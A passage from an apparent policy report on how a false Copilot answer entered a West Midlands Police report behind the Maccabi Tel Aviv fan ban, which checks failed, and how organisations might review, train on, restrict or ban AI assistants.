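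Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that the false match first appeared in the written report, eight days after the decision. The match therefore did not cause the original decision, although some headlines implied it had. The error still mattered because the chair intended to use that report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee reports confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder at the club's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The police had treated the events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" for recommending the ban. The committee doesn't say which claims came from Copilot, and the only advisory group meeting it cites as using them is the one on 24 October, so the public can't tell whether they affected the decision.

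Several people could have caught the false match.

| Stage | Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Copilot search | Look up the club's past results | Nobody compared the claim with another source |
| The force's intelligence team | Assess the claim before it went into the report | Some of the material bypassed the team, and its commander for this match had no part in the report |
| Senior officers | Ask for the source of each factual claim | The report apparently had approval from the most senior level |
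| The advisory group | Ask the police for the same sources | The chair had asked for "robust" information and intended to rely on the report |
| Evidence to inspectors and MPs | Consult a record of the searches behind the report | Guildford denied the use of AI and later had to correct himself |

The first check would have taken a few minutes and needed no special access. Later readers had less reason to suspect the claim, because it was no longer linked to Copilot and appeared in an official police document. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, who headed the force's football unit, told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that information is anything that might inform a decision, while intelligence has been assessed. The Copilot answer was only information, but it went into a report alongside intelligence.

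Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements in the report and attributes only one, about the West Ham match, to Copilot. Another said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told his inspectors the number was 1,200. The Dutch police said they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but in connection with a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing people into a river, whereas the Dutch said that somebody had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced the force's assessment. Review by colleagues who share that view is a weak check, even if many of them sign the document.

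The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), opened an investigation into the conduct of those involved and wrote to the committee about it in August.

### Review rules

Requiring someone to review every answer does not guarantee that most wrong answers will be caught. In *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit*, the UK's Government Communications (2025) argues that reviewers need enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the output. It gives an invented example of a manager who must check an AI tool's scores for job applicants. The scores look plausible, her employer chose the tool, and she approves them all. The toolkit is guidance based on behavioural research and the team's experience of running its own AI tool, so it explains why review may fail but doesn't measure how often.

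A second reviewer helps much more if they check the answers independently. In the example of 1,000 answers, the first review leaves 30 errors. A second reviewer who independently catches 40% of those would leave 18. One who assumes a colleague has already checked, and catches only 10%, would leave 27.

Staff may therefore do better to check fewer answers thoroughly. In the 25 hours they spent on 500 quick checks, they could spend 15 minutes on each of 100 answers that will affect a decision. If 5% of those are wrong and staff catch 90% of the errors, they will find four or five instead of 20, but these are the errors most likely to do harm. A useful rule for such answers would require staff to open the source, check its date, and compare every name, number and event with a second source, which would have exposed the West Ham match.

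### Training and warnings

There is stronger evidence that training makes users more satisfied than that it makes them more careful. In the Department for Business and Trade's trial, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were significantly more satisfied with it and more likely to recommend it. This may be because people who already liked Copilot spent more time learning it. The comparison also didn't measure how many errors users caught, and satisfied users may check answers less.

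Short explanations are even less effective. The one that Li and Aral tested did not change trust on average, and it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. However, that explanation was Google's own text about how high-quality web results reduce hallucinations, so it was partly an advertisement. Training in which staff practise on false answers might work better, especially if the examples include outdated policies as well as invented ones.

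A standing warning is very easy to add, but Government Communications expects such notices to have little effect on their own, partly because few people read them. The department's staff varied widely in how well they knew its rules for Copilot. Some had not read the security guidance, and others confused Microsoft 365 Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate tool they could also use. Confidence marks are harder to overlook, but a mark that lowers trust in true and false statements alike may lead staff to reject good answers without catching many more bad ones.

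### Restricted uses and bans

The British trial gives some support for restricting an assistant to suitable tasks. Interviewees found Copilot useful for administration and for handling large numbers of documents, but less useful for legal and policy work, where exact wording and context matter. The department drew this mostly from 13 interviews with pilot participants, and the planned interview with a lawyer did not take place, so the evidence is suggestive at best. An organisation could let staff use the assistant to find a policy on visitor logs but require them to quote the policy itself in any decision. This would keep much of the time saved on searching and make staff open the source, though it wouldn't help when the source is old or false.

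A ban prevents errors only if people obey it. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026) records a member of the Home Affairs Committee telling the Commons that West Midlands Police had been considering AI at the time but had not yet authorised it. Somebody used Copilot anyway. One case can't establish how well bans work, because nobody hears about the false answers that a ban prevented. But it does show a risk of relying on one. The force's leaders denied the use of AI for weeks, and an organisation that believes nobody uses a tool is unlikely to keep records of what it produced or train people to check it. Nearly all respondents in Ireland's small survey of public bodies were also concerned about unapproved tools.

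Blocking the software is more reliable than forbidding it, at least on the organisation's own computers. Even if everyone obeys a ban, the organisation loses the 950 correct answers in the example along with the 50 wrong ones, and staff go back to searching and summarising by hand, where they also make mistakes. A ban is easiest to justify where a false answer could do serious harm and nobody has the time or knowledge to check it.
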